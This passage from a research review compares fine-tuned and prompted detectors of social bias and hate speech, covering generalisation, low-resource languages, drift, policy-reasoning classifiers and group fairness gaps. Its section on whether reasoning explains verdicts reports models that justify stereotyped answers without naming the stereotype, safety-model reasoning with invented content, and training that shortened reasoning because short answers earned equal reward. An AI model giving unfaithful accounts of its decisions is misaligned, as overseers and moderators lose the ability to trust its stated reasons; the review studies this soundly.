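Early studies outside bias detection found that in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt, coped better with unfamiliar data than fine-tuning did. But *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) points out that these studies typically compared a prompted GPT-3 (175 billion weights) with a much smaller fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large (350 million).

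Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting using the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and the same number of examples, usually 16. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary datasets, a model can often guess the answer from how many words the sentences share, so the researchers tested the models on pairs where that shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor" share every word, but neither follows from the other. At 13 billion weights, fine-tuning did better on these pairs by 8 to 11 points, depending on the training data. At 30 billion, the two methods did about equally well.

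The smallest fine-tuned models did poorly on the new pairs, and more training data improved their scores only on familiar pairs. Most bias detectors use encoders in this size range. Encoders have a different design from the models in the experiment, but detectors trained on BABE also rely on shortcuts, so the finding probably applies to bias detectors too.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that 50 labelled examples from the new data were enough to pick the checkpoint that would do best on it. A team moving a detector to a new source could try this with little labelling, although it would need more than 50 posts if bias is rare in that source.

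Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reached a conclusion more favourable to prompting. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. In one test, the training texts described fictional celebrities, always with the name first, and the model then had to pick the name that matched a description. The fine-tuned model almost never chose correctly, while the model with all the texts in its prompt almost always did. Fine-tuning matched prompting when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the training texts and added them to the training data.

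Learning facts is a different task from learning to label texts, and Lampinen and colleagues note that most earlier comparisons concerned labeling. Their result is most relevant to background knowledge. If a team fine-tunes a model on a glossary that always puts each coded phrase before the group it refers to, the model might not be able to use that knowledge in the other direction, for example to name the phrases that target a given group. Putting the glossary in the prompt avoids the problem. None of these studies tested this on bias, and Lampinen and colleagues used only one model.

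In the most tightly controlled comparison, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which fixed rules determine which strings of symbols are allowed. The models had to tell valid strings from slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the language the models had learned. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the new language was close to the old one.

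This matches results on unfamiliar bias datasets, where encoders' lead narrows or disappears, as it did in *PersonaHate*. But tests on artificial languages leave out what may be prompting's main advantage in bias detection, a large model's existing knowledge of many stereotypes. Ghosh, Das and colleagues also gave no instructions, and neither they nor Mosbach and colleagues tested a prompt with a written definition. Their experiments therefore measure learning from examples and provide little evidence about detectors that work from a policy.

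### Languages with few labels

Roman Urdu is Urdu written in Latin letters, as many people in Pakistan and India write it online. It has no standard spelling, so the word for "good" may appear as "acha" or "achaa", and "badal" can mean "cloud" or "change". *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on 72,771 comments, 18% of them toxic.

| Detector | Labelled comments | Macro-F1 |
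|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 43,700 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 10 in each prompt | 0.86 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 43,700 | 0.82 |
| Multilingual BERT, best fill-in-the-blank template | 128 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | None | 0.67 |

Fine-tuned Mistral missed 10% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 2% of the non-toxic ones. Multilingual BERT, trained on the same comments, missed 29% and wrongly flagged 7%. The choice of starting model therefore made a large difference even on familiar data, perhaps because BERT had learned less about this way of writing during pretraining.

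GPT-3.5's few-shot score is too high because Zubair took the prompt's ten examples from the batch being tested. A typical batch of 100 comments has only about 18 toxic ones, and five of the examples were toxic, so the prompt contained the correct labels for more than a quarter of the toxic comments. If GPT-3.5 classified every comment in its prompt correctly, its macro-F1 on the rest would be about 0.82. That would still be impressive, because it matches BERT fine-tuned on over 40,000 comments.

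Many languages lack the 43,700 labelled comments available for training in this one. BERT trained on only 128 labels did about as well as GPT-3.5 with no examples, but GPT-3.5 did far better with a few examples in its prompt. A team starting out in a language with few labels would do better to use its first ones as prompt examples. This conclusion is limited because the labels record general toxicity, which includes plain insults, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

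Prompted large models also beat fine-tuned encoders on English, Spanish and Urdu tweets in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025). GPT-3.5 had the highest macro-F1 in English (0.87) and Spanish (0.85), and Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest in Urdu. Both kinds of model still struggled with implicit hate, such as sarcasm, in English, where it accounted for 102 of GPT-3.5's errors and 143 of RoBERTa's.

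In *ProBel*, the fine-tuned propaganda detector had a wider lead over GPT-5 in Arabic than in English, but it had been trained on labeled Arabic examples. A team without labels in the target language can fine-tune a multilingual model on English and apply it directly, but this tends to work poorly for hate speech, according to *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022). That paper recommends training first on a language with plenty of data, then on a small sample from the target language. It tested samples of various sizes in Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese and Italian.

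### Coded language and change over time

A detector can also encounter unfamiliar language on the platform it was built for. People who want to avoid moderation give ordinary words a second, hostile meaning. "Snowflake" still refers to the weather and "ratchet" to a tool, but both are also insults. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) narrowed more than 21,000 candidate terms to a lexicon of 19 such words, which together have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones. A filter that blocks these words would also block their harmless uses, and a classifier can't learn a new sense from labels that predate it.

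The sharpest measured drop comes from Italian. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) describes an experiment that trained two detectors and tested them on 2,000 new texts from each later month. Within six months, F1 fell by 0.227 for a BERT model adapted for Italian and by 0.284 for an older kind of classifier. Franzese and colleagues cite drops of more than 10–15% in macro-F1, probably from the same experiment. New slang alone is unlikely to explain such a large loss within months. News events also change what people post about, and changes in the share of hateful posts affect F1.

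That last effect explains most of the decline in a more recent study. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 prompted and fine-tuned models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts fell over the period for most models, including from 0.76 to 0.60 for GPT-4o. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

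But hateful posts also became rarer in the sample. One small model answered "not hateful" every time, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. This change alone would lower the F1 of a detector that flags everything from 0.67 to 0.45. With the hateful share known, the error rates follow from the published scores:

| Model | Recall, 2017 | Recall, 2022 | False positive rate, 2017 | False positive rate, 2022 |
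|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80% | 81% | 30% | 36% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the first round of DynaHate | 27% | 23% | 0% | 7% |

Neither model got much worse at catching hate. Judging by the scores, only about 120 of the posts are from 2017, so even the rise in false alarms could be partly chance. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, after the last of these posts, so they can't be used to test how well a prompted model handles language newer than its training data.

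Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new vocabulary more directly with 341 pairs of sentences, the second of which swapped one word for a recent coinage with the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 on 15%, compared with 4% to 6% for four fine-tuned RoBERTa models. The lower rates don't prove that fine-tuned detectors handle new words better, since a model that flags very little will rarely change its verdict. OpenAI's moderation tool never changed its verdict because it gave every sentence the same label.

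Standard benchmarks did not predict which models would do well on the dated posts. The correlation between the models' rankings on those posts and on the Implicit Hate Corpus was −0.28 (90% confidence interval −0.60 to 0.11). A team choosing a detector for current posts therefore needs to test it on a sample of current posts.

Franzese and colleagues warn that large models also tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. A researcher who prompts a model to measure prejudice in old newspapers could therefore find hostility in sentences that readers at the time would have considered neutral. Stating the date in the prompt might help, but Franzese and colleagues instead hid the word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions.

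## Training a model to reason from written rules

Some developers fine-tune a generative model to reason through written rules before it gives a verdict, which combines the flexibility of prompting with the benefits of training. BiasGuard, a research system from Zhejiang University, uses this method to detect social bias, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies it to any policy a developer supplies.

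### BiasGuard's rules

Fan, Chen and Liu (2025), in *BiasGuard*, began by writing rules based on sociological research. Their prompt takes a model through each text in five steps:

1. Identify the groups that the text names or implies, and the behaviour or traits it links to them.
2. Compare this with a definition of the relevant type of bias, such as gender or age bias.
3. Decide what kind of statement it is: a direct claim, a report of someone else's view, a qualified claim, a rhetorical question, sarcasm or a denial.
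4. Apply seven standards. Six cover overgeneralisation, subjective wording, stereotypes, vagueness, exclusion and missing evidence, and the seventh warns against overprotective judgements.
5. Answer yes or no, with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

For the surveyor sentence, the first step should produce the group "women" and the trait "unreliable at measuring". The third step matters most for comments that repeat a prejudice to reject it, since a denied stereotype counts as unbiased under the rules. Some of the standards are very broad. Under one, words like "bad" and "better" are signs of bias, so a model that applied it literally would flag ordinary opinions, including most restaurant reviews.

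### From a teacher's reasoning to preference pairs

BiasGuard's training texts come from RedditBias and ToxiGen. In the first stage, a larger teacher model receives the rules and a text, and writes out its reasoning four times. Fan, Chen and Liu check its verdicts against the dataset's label and use the reasoning to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights. This is supervised training, as for an ordinary classifier, but the model learns to produce the reasoning as well as the label.

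In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes eight responses of its own to each text, with a setting that makes them more varied. The researchers pair responses that reach the correct verdict with responses that don't. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(β log [π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)])

Here x is the text, w is the correct response and l is the wrong one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole response, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from the first stage assigns to it. As before, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the correct response relative to that of the wrong one. At the start, the ratio π/π₀ is 1 for both responses, so the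 loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the correct response ten times as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

The paper calls this stage reinforcement learning, and the model does learn from its own attempts. But DPO needs no separate reward model, and the paper's appendix contrasts it with the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A pair needs one correct and one wrong response, so texts that the model gets wrong all eight times, which may include the subtlest ones, contribute nothing to this stage. The pairs also depend only on the label, so a response that reaches the correct label through bad reasoning still counts as the better one.

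### How much of the gain comes from the rules

Fan, Chen and Liu compared BiasGuard with existing classifiers and with prompted models, both with and without the rules. The table shows accuracy in percent for most of these detectors. The averages give each dataset equal weight and are not from the paper.

| Detector | ToxiGen | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus | RedditBias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
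| ToxiGen classifier | 90.3 | 41.3 | 55.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 60.2 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 60.9 | 25.5 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (the teacher) | 70.3 | 45.0 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o with rules | 68.4 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 70.9 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with rules | 63.3 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
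| DeepSeek-R1 32B with rules | 70.8 | 62.4 | 93.6 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| BiasGuard, 14B | 73.2 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 75.7 |

Putting the rules in the prompt raised the three general models' averages by 15 to 22 points. BiasGuard, which was trained, averaged less than 2 points above GPT-4o with the rules. That lead comes from the two datasets that supplied BiasGuard's training texts. On the other three datasets, BiasGuard averaged 75.4, GPT-4o with the rules 75.6, and Llama with the rules 75.8.

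The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. BiasGuard scored 19 points higher than its teacher on Implicit Toxicity but 20 points lower on SBIC, although both used the same rules. The SBIC scores are nearly all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a sample of only 250 texts. That would give BiasGuard's score a standard error of about 3 points. The gap to the teacher is much too large to be chance, but GPT-4o's 7-point lead on SBIC is less certain.

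The rules seem to have corrected different errors on different datasets. On SBIC, they cut GPT-4o's "over-fairness" score, the paper's measure of false alarms, from 40 to 6. On Implicit Toxicity, that score stayed at about 5 while accuracy rose by 21 points, so the rules must have helped GPT-4o detect bias it had missed. Fan, Chen and Liu attribute the unaided models' poor results mainly to oversensitivity, which fits the SBIC results but not those on Implicit Toxicity.

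Accuracy can also overstate a detector's ability on Implicit Toxicity. OpenAI's moderation tool got only 25.5% of the texts right with almost no false alarms, so about three quarters of them must be biased. A detector that flagged every text would therefore match the accuracy of GPT-4o with rules. The low over-fairness scores show that neither GPT-4o nor BiasGuard simply flagged everything.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy helped the older models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested far less. BiasGuard's rules may work better because they include a procedure for reading a sentence and exceptions for quotation and denial. But the step-by-step instructions and the standards come in the same prompt, so it is unclear from the GPT-4o results which of them helped. In a separate test on the 14-billion-parameter model, Fan, Chen and Liu found that the rules alone raised accuracy and that the DPO stage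 added a significant further gain. Training therefore improves that model, but there is little evidence that it works better than a good prompt on unfamiliar data.

An ordinary classifier still has a big advantage on the dataset it was trained on. The ToxiGen classifier scored 90% on ToxiGen, 17 points more than BiasGuard, which had also trained on part of that dataset. But the classifier scored only 41% on Implicit Toxicity, while BiasGuard scored between 71% and 81% on all five datasets.

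More recent models also benefit from detailed rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave such models different amounts of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social media platform. With only the names and short descriptions of the categories, the models flagged far more of 1,000 random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. For the best model, Gemini 3.5, rules and examples worked about equally well, with an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with past decisions as examples. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, so each missed post lowers recall by about 4 points and small differences mean little. The policy covers pornography and self-harm as well as intolerance.

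### gpt-oss-safeguard

BiasGuard was trained on a single set of rules, so it was not taught to follow others. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for developers who want to write their own rules. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. Given a policy and a text, it writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

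OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the versions they were trained from. In the first test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The other two tests used public moderation datasets.

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
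|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

Policy training raised the larger model's score on the first test by 14 points, to slightly above that of gpt-5-thinking. The strict scoring makes this gain look larger than it would on a single policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and errors were independent, accuracy on each would have risen from about 80% to 86%, which would fit the gains of 3 to 4 points on the public datasets.

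These are general moderation policies, and OpenAI doesn't report separate results for detecting bias. It did test the models on BBQ, which measures whether a model's own answers rely on stereotypes, not whether it can find them in someone else's text. Policy training raised the larger model's accuracy from 87% to 93% on questions where the scenario doesn't give enough information to answer.

Later work supports OpenAI's concession that a dedicated classifier can still do better if it has tens of thousands of good labels. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier from the company Reflection that receives no policy and writes no reasoning. They trained it on 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 scored by a larger model, all under one policy with 14 categories of harm. They gave gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy in its prompt.

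| Detector | F1, users' requests | F1, chatbots' answers | Harmful requests caught at 5% false positives | Harmful answers caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 89.0 | 79% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5 | 67.9 | 66% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7 | 64.7 | 62% | 31% |

On hate and harassment, the category closest to social bias, Iris caught 85% of harmful requests with the same threshold, compared with 79% for the best of the other models. But Reflection wrote the policy and used it both to train Iris and to build the test, so Iris had the advantage of being tested on a policy it was trained on. Language models also supplied most of the labels, and they agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 88% of requests and 83% of answers, so the classifier may have learned the labelling models' mistakes.

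The last two columns also show a practical weakness of reasoning models. By the time such a model writes its verdict, it usually assigns that verdict a probability close to 0 or 1, so a team can't easily make the model slightly stricter or more lenient. With its default verdicts, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b wrongly flagged 8.6% of the safe answers and, judging by its F1, caught about 61% of the harmful ones. Lowering the false positive rate to 5% halved the share of harmful answers it caught.

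### Rules with exceptions

An exception to a rule, such as BiasGuard's for stereotypes that a writer denies, may have its own conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle such rules, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies that language models wrote. Discrimination is one of its ten subject areas. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. A second set adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and a third states similar rules using invented concepts.

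The models had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke, usually five to seven. The table shows how often they got the whole set right, first with the full policy in the prompt and then with one rule at a time.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
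| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the whole set right when the policy contained exceptions. It recovered when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, so it can apply an exception but can't keep track of dozens of connected rules. A team with a long definition of bias could split it into separate questions. The researchers had organised the relevant context for each rule in advance, though, so the team would first have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

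In a common error that is especially relevant to bias, models matched a keyword to a rule without checking who had made the statement or whether the speaker agreed with it. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a view as a chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it.

### Newer models that follow a supplied policy

If a training text has the same label every time it appears, a model fine-tuned on policies can learn the labels and ignore the policy, a failure that does not show up in ordinary test scores. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) address this with a method they call contradictory example training, which relies on the fact that one policy may forbid a text that another allows. They report that their 9-billion-parameter model equals or beats frontier models across seven kinds of harm, including hate speech.

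Mistral's Shieldstral uses the same idea without any written reasoning. The model receives a text and a yes-or-no question, and answers in one word. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) paired each training text with a question that applies to it and a closely related one that doesn't. For instance, a text that encourages arson appears once with a question about physical violence and once with a question about a neighbouring category. On categories designed separately from the training data, training on public datasets alone gave an F1 of 61, and adding the contrasting pairs raised it to 84.

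The final version has 3 billion weights. It and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged an F1 of 84.9 on standard text benchmarks, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored higher on the new categories, 94.1 to 91.3. Written reasoning may therefore help most when a policy is unfamiliar, although the larger model's size could also explain the difference.

Safety models may do much worse on ordinary social media posts. In the Bluesky test, Shieldstral flagged 34% of random posts, compared with 10% for a general Mistral model with the same policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general Llama 4 model reached 0.44. Developers train these safety models largely on chatbot conversations, where a much larger share of examples is harmful. The study didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which can't process images.

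Other developers have kept the reasoning but given it more structure. The model in *LPG* (2026) must analyse the writer's intent and then select the relevant parts of the policy before it gives a verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes another reasoning model that, like gpt-oss-safeguard, takes its policy at the time of use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies, in the form of prompts, for developers who don't want to write their own.

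Following rules more closely can't help a model catch hostile text that the rules allow. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation systems on hostility that technically complies with written policies, and current systems fail to detect it. For example, a writer who argues politely that a group would be happier elsewhere may not break any rule against insults or threats. A team could write a broader rule, but it might also catch legitimate arguments about immigration.

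### Whether the reasoning explains the verdict

Written reasoning would be useful if it showed a moderator why a detector flagged a post. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, writes in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the model can explain its decisions because it is a reasoning model. OpenAI is more cautious, warning that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. Fan, Chen and Liu likewise acknowledge that nobody can verify BiasGuard's reasoning.

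*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues on BBQ, in which models gave stereotyped answers and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. A bias detector could similarly flag a post because it names a minority, then justify the decision by citing a rule about generalisation.

Newer models' explanations are more reliable but still sometimes misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in a similar case. Explanations generally helped, but about 7% of those from frontier models led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two small models. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than kill four women, explaining that it avoids acting when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders,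 it chose to kill the four men rather than let the four women die.

Training can make the reasoning worse if it rewards only the verdict. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trained models to detect hateful memes, first on written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. In one example, the second stage led the model to recognise a dehumanising stereotype about disability that it had earlier dismissed as dark humour. But on another dataset the reasoning became much shorter during training, because short answers earned the same reward. Adding a reward for the length of the reasoning prevented this, though longer reasoning isn't necessarily more honest.

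People also struggle to judge whether a cited rule supports a verdict. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues had two open models quote the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their decisions. When the models disagreed on a post, two of the researchers judged which model had better support for its decision, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25). A more informative check is to rerun the post as a contrast example with the group changed, or with the cited rule deleted from the prompt. If the verdict never changes, the stated reason probably doesn't determine it.

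## Which groups each method misjudges

A detector can have a high overall score and still miss far more bias against some groups than against others. If an auditor uses such a detector to compare how often a collection of texts targets women and Muslims, the result will partly reflect the detector's errors. Fine-tuned and prompted detectors both have this problem, but they don't always fail on the same texts.

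### Gaps between target groups

Majumdar and colleagues used two measures of unevenness on their twelve-dataset benchmark. One compares the nine characteristics that a text can target:

Δ = max |P(m) − P(m′)|, over all pairs of characteristics m and m′

P(m) is the false negative rate or the false positive rate for characteristic m. If a detector misses 5% of the texts that target religion, 15% of those that target age and 25% of those that target nationality, Δ for the false negative rate is 0.20.

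The other measure compares texts that target two characteristics at once with texts that target only one of them:

G = max |P(m and m′) − P(x)|, where x is m or m′

If a detector misses 40% of the texts aimed at both gender and race, 10% of those aimed only at gender, and 5% of those aimed only at race, G is 0.35. The table shows both measures for missed bias.

| Detector | Largest gap between characteristics (Δ) | Gender with sexual orientation (G) | Gender with race (G) |
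|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4-9B, no examples | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| GLM-4-9B, ten examples | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, ten examples | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa-large, unweighted loss | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-large, weighted loss | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
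| DeBERTa-v2-XL, weighted loss | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The largest gap between characteristics was about 0.6 for the small models without examples and about 0.2 for the best fine-tuned encoders. The encoders' smaller gap came from the weighted loss. Without it, their gaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The four general models with ten retrieved examples had gaps of 0.20 to 0.35, and Qwen-2.5-72B matched the best encoders.

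Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage on false positives, where the gap between characteristics was at most 0.08 for every fine-tuned model. For the general models, the gap was 0.07 to 0.21 with ten examples and 0.31 to 0.43 without any.

Both methods did poorly on bias about nationality and physical appearance. Qwen-2.5-72B was also weak on disability, age and socioeconomic status, which are less common in the benchmark. Fine-tuning improved F1 most on age and socioeconomic status.

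Δ depends only on the two most extreme characteristics, so chance alone can produce a gap. If a detector's true miss rate were 10% for all nine characteristics and the test had 100 texts for each, the measured Δ would still average about 0.09. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) likewise shows that the measured gap between the best- and worst-served language communities is too large when a system serves them all equally well. A gap of 0.6 is far too large to be chance, but small differences between detectors mean little. Llama-3.1-70B's Δ of 0.27, for example, has a margin of error of 0.10.

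### Texts aimed at two groups

On texts that target both gender and sexual orientation, Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples did much better than RoBERTa-large, with a gap of 0.16 compared with 0.44, although RoBERTa-large did better on single characteristics. This reversal doesn't hold for all models, since DeBERTa-v2-XL did about as well as Qwen-2.5-72B on this pair and better than GLM-4-9B. The reversal is more consistent on texts that target both gender and race, where three of the four general models had gaps of 0.09 to 0.14 and the weighted encoders had gaps of 0.25 to 0.37.

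In many of these misses, the detector probably flagged the text but named only one of its targets. DeBERTa-v2-XL, for example, flagged nearly all the biased posts from SBIC, one of the sources of two-target texts. Such errors matter little to a moderator but could mislead an auditor, because abuse of lesbians might count towards sexual orientation but not gender.

Fine-tuned models may learn to assign only one label because about 88% of the biased texts have only one, though Majumdar and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose every training text containing a certain insult is labelled "sexual orientation" and one in ten is also labelled "gender". If the model can't distinguish those texts from the rest, its best estimate of the probability of "gender" is 0.1 for all of them, which is too low to add the second label. Even if training gave the texts labelled "gender" a weight of 4, the estimate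 would be only 0.31.

The weighted loss narrowed both two-group gaps for every encoder, as the hypothesis predicts. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because weighting makes a model assign more labels whatever the cause of the misses. The twelve source datasets may also have inconsistent second labels. Retraining an encoder on more two-target texts, with everything else unchanged, would be a better test.

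Prompting alone doesn't avoid the problem. Without examples, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.74 for gender combined with sexual orientation, the largest of any general model. The retrieved examples may have helped because they included answers with two category codes.

### The same sentence about different groups

These gaps are measured on different texts for each group, so a detector may do badly on a group because the texts about that group are harder. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by changing only the group. They inserted each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, into 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite. They then prompted four recent models to classify each sentence as hateful or not.

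All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences (9%) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 1% when they were about other groups. This gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women.

The models' explanations also differed by group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations showed this contrast for 22 of the 30 sentences it missed. These explanations may not reveal what caused a verdict, but the verdicts differed regardless.

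Fine-tuned models also misjudge some groups more than others. Wang and Song note that in the 2021 HateCheck study, fine-tuned BERT classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. Most HateCheck sentences are openly hostile, so the gap could be larger or smaller for implied bias.

Comparing sentences that differ only in the group they mention also showed that some of the apparent unfairness came from the test itself. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On sentences that all seven groups shared, the excess fell to 3.6 points. The false alarms on reclaimed slurs still matter,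 because in a moderation system they would silence members of the group.

### Political slant in prompted detectors

A prompted model's political leanings could also affect which texts it labels as biased. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label news articles as left, right, center or uncertain. One of their datasets contains 1,022 sets of three articles on the same event, one each from the left, right and center. GPT-3.5 called left-leaning articles "center" about 6 points more often than right-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model leans left, since a left-leaning reader might find a left-leaning article balanced.

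Slant may also be harder to detect in left-leaning articles because, as Lin and colleagues found, it tends to appear late in the text. The direction of the error varied by topic. In coverage of the Trump administration, GPT-3.5 called right-leaning articles "center" far more often than left-leaning ones.

Later tests suggest that slant depends on the model and the task. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how several models classified articles on topics such as immigration and abortion. The kinds of errors differed significantly between models, most of all between Qwen and Gemini.

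*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found less cause for concern. Four models with different reported leanings, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, agreed with human labels of partisanship about as well as GPT-4o did. The study's conclusions about left- and right-leaning stations held with every model. The paper acknowledges that its human labellers may share GPT's leanings, but that wouldn't explain why models with different leanings led to the same conclusions.

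A model can also misrepresent political opinion by choosing the neutral label too often. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small models on 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it. The models put opposition at only 28% to 44% and labeled too many tweets neutral. The study tested opinion detection, not bias detection, but a similar tendency could lead a news bias detector to label slanted articles as balanced.

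The prompt itself can introduce bias. In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told four models to label posts as annotators with particular identities. Changing the identity, such as from "Muslim" to "not Muslim" or from "female" to "not female", changed the label on 2% to 12% of posts. These figures measure the effect of an assigned identity, not a model's default bias.

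In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) assigned political personas to models. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the persona affected which side's content the models flagged as harmful. Larger models' judgments differed more between left- and right-wing personas. A team that adds a persona to its prompt could therefore introduce a political slant without seeing much change in overall accuracy.

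### Annotators' prejudices and dialect

A trained classifier can pick up the prejudices of the people who labelled its data. The best-documented case involves African American English. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, which found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was in the labels.

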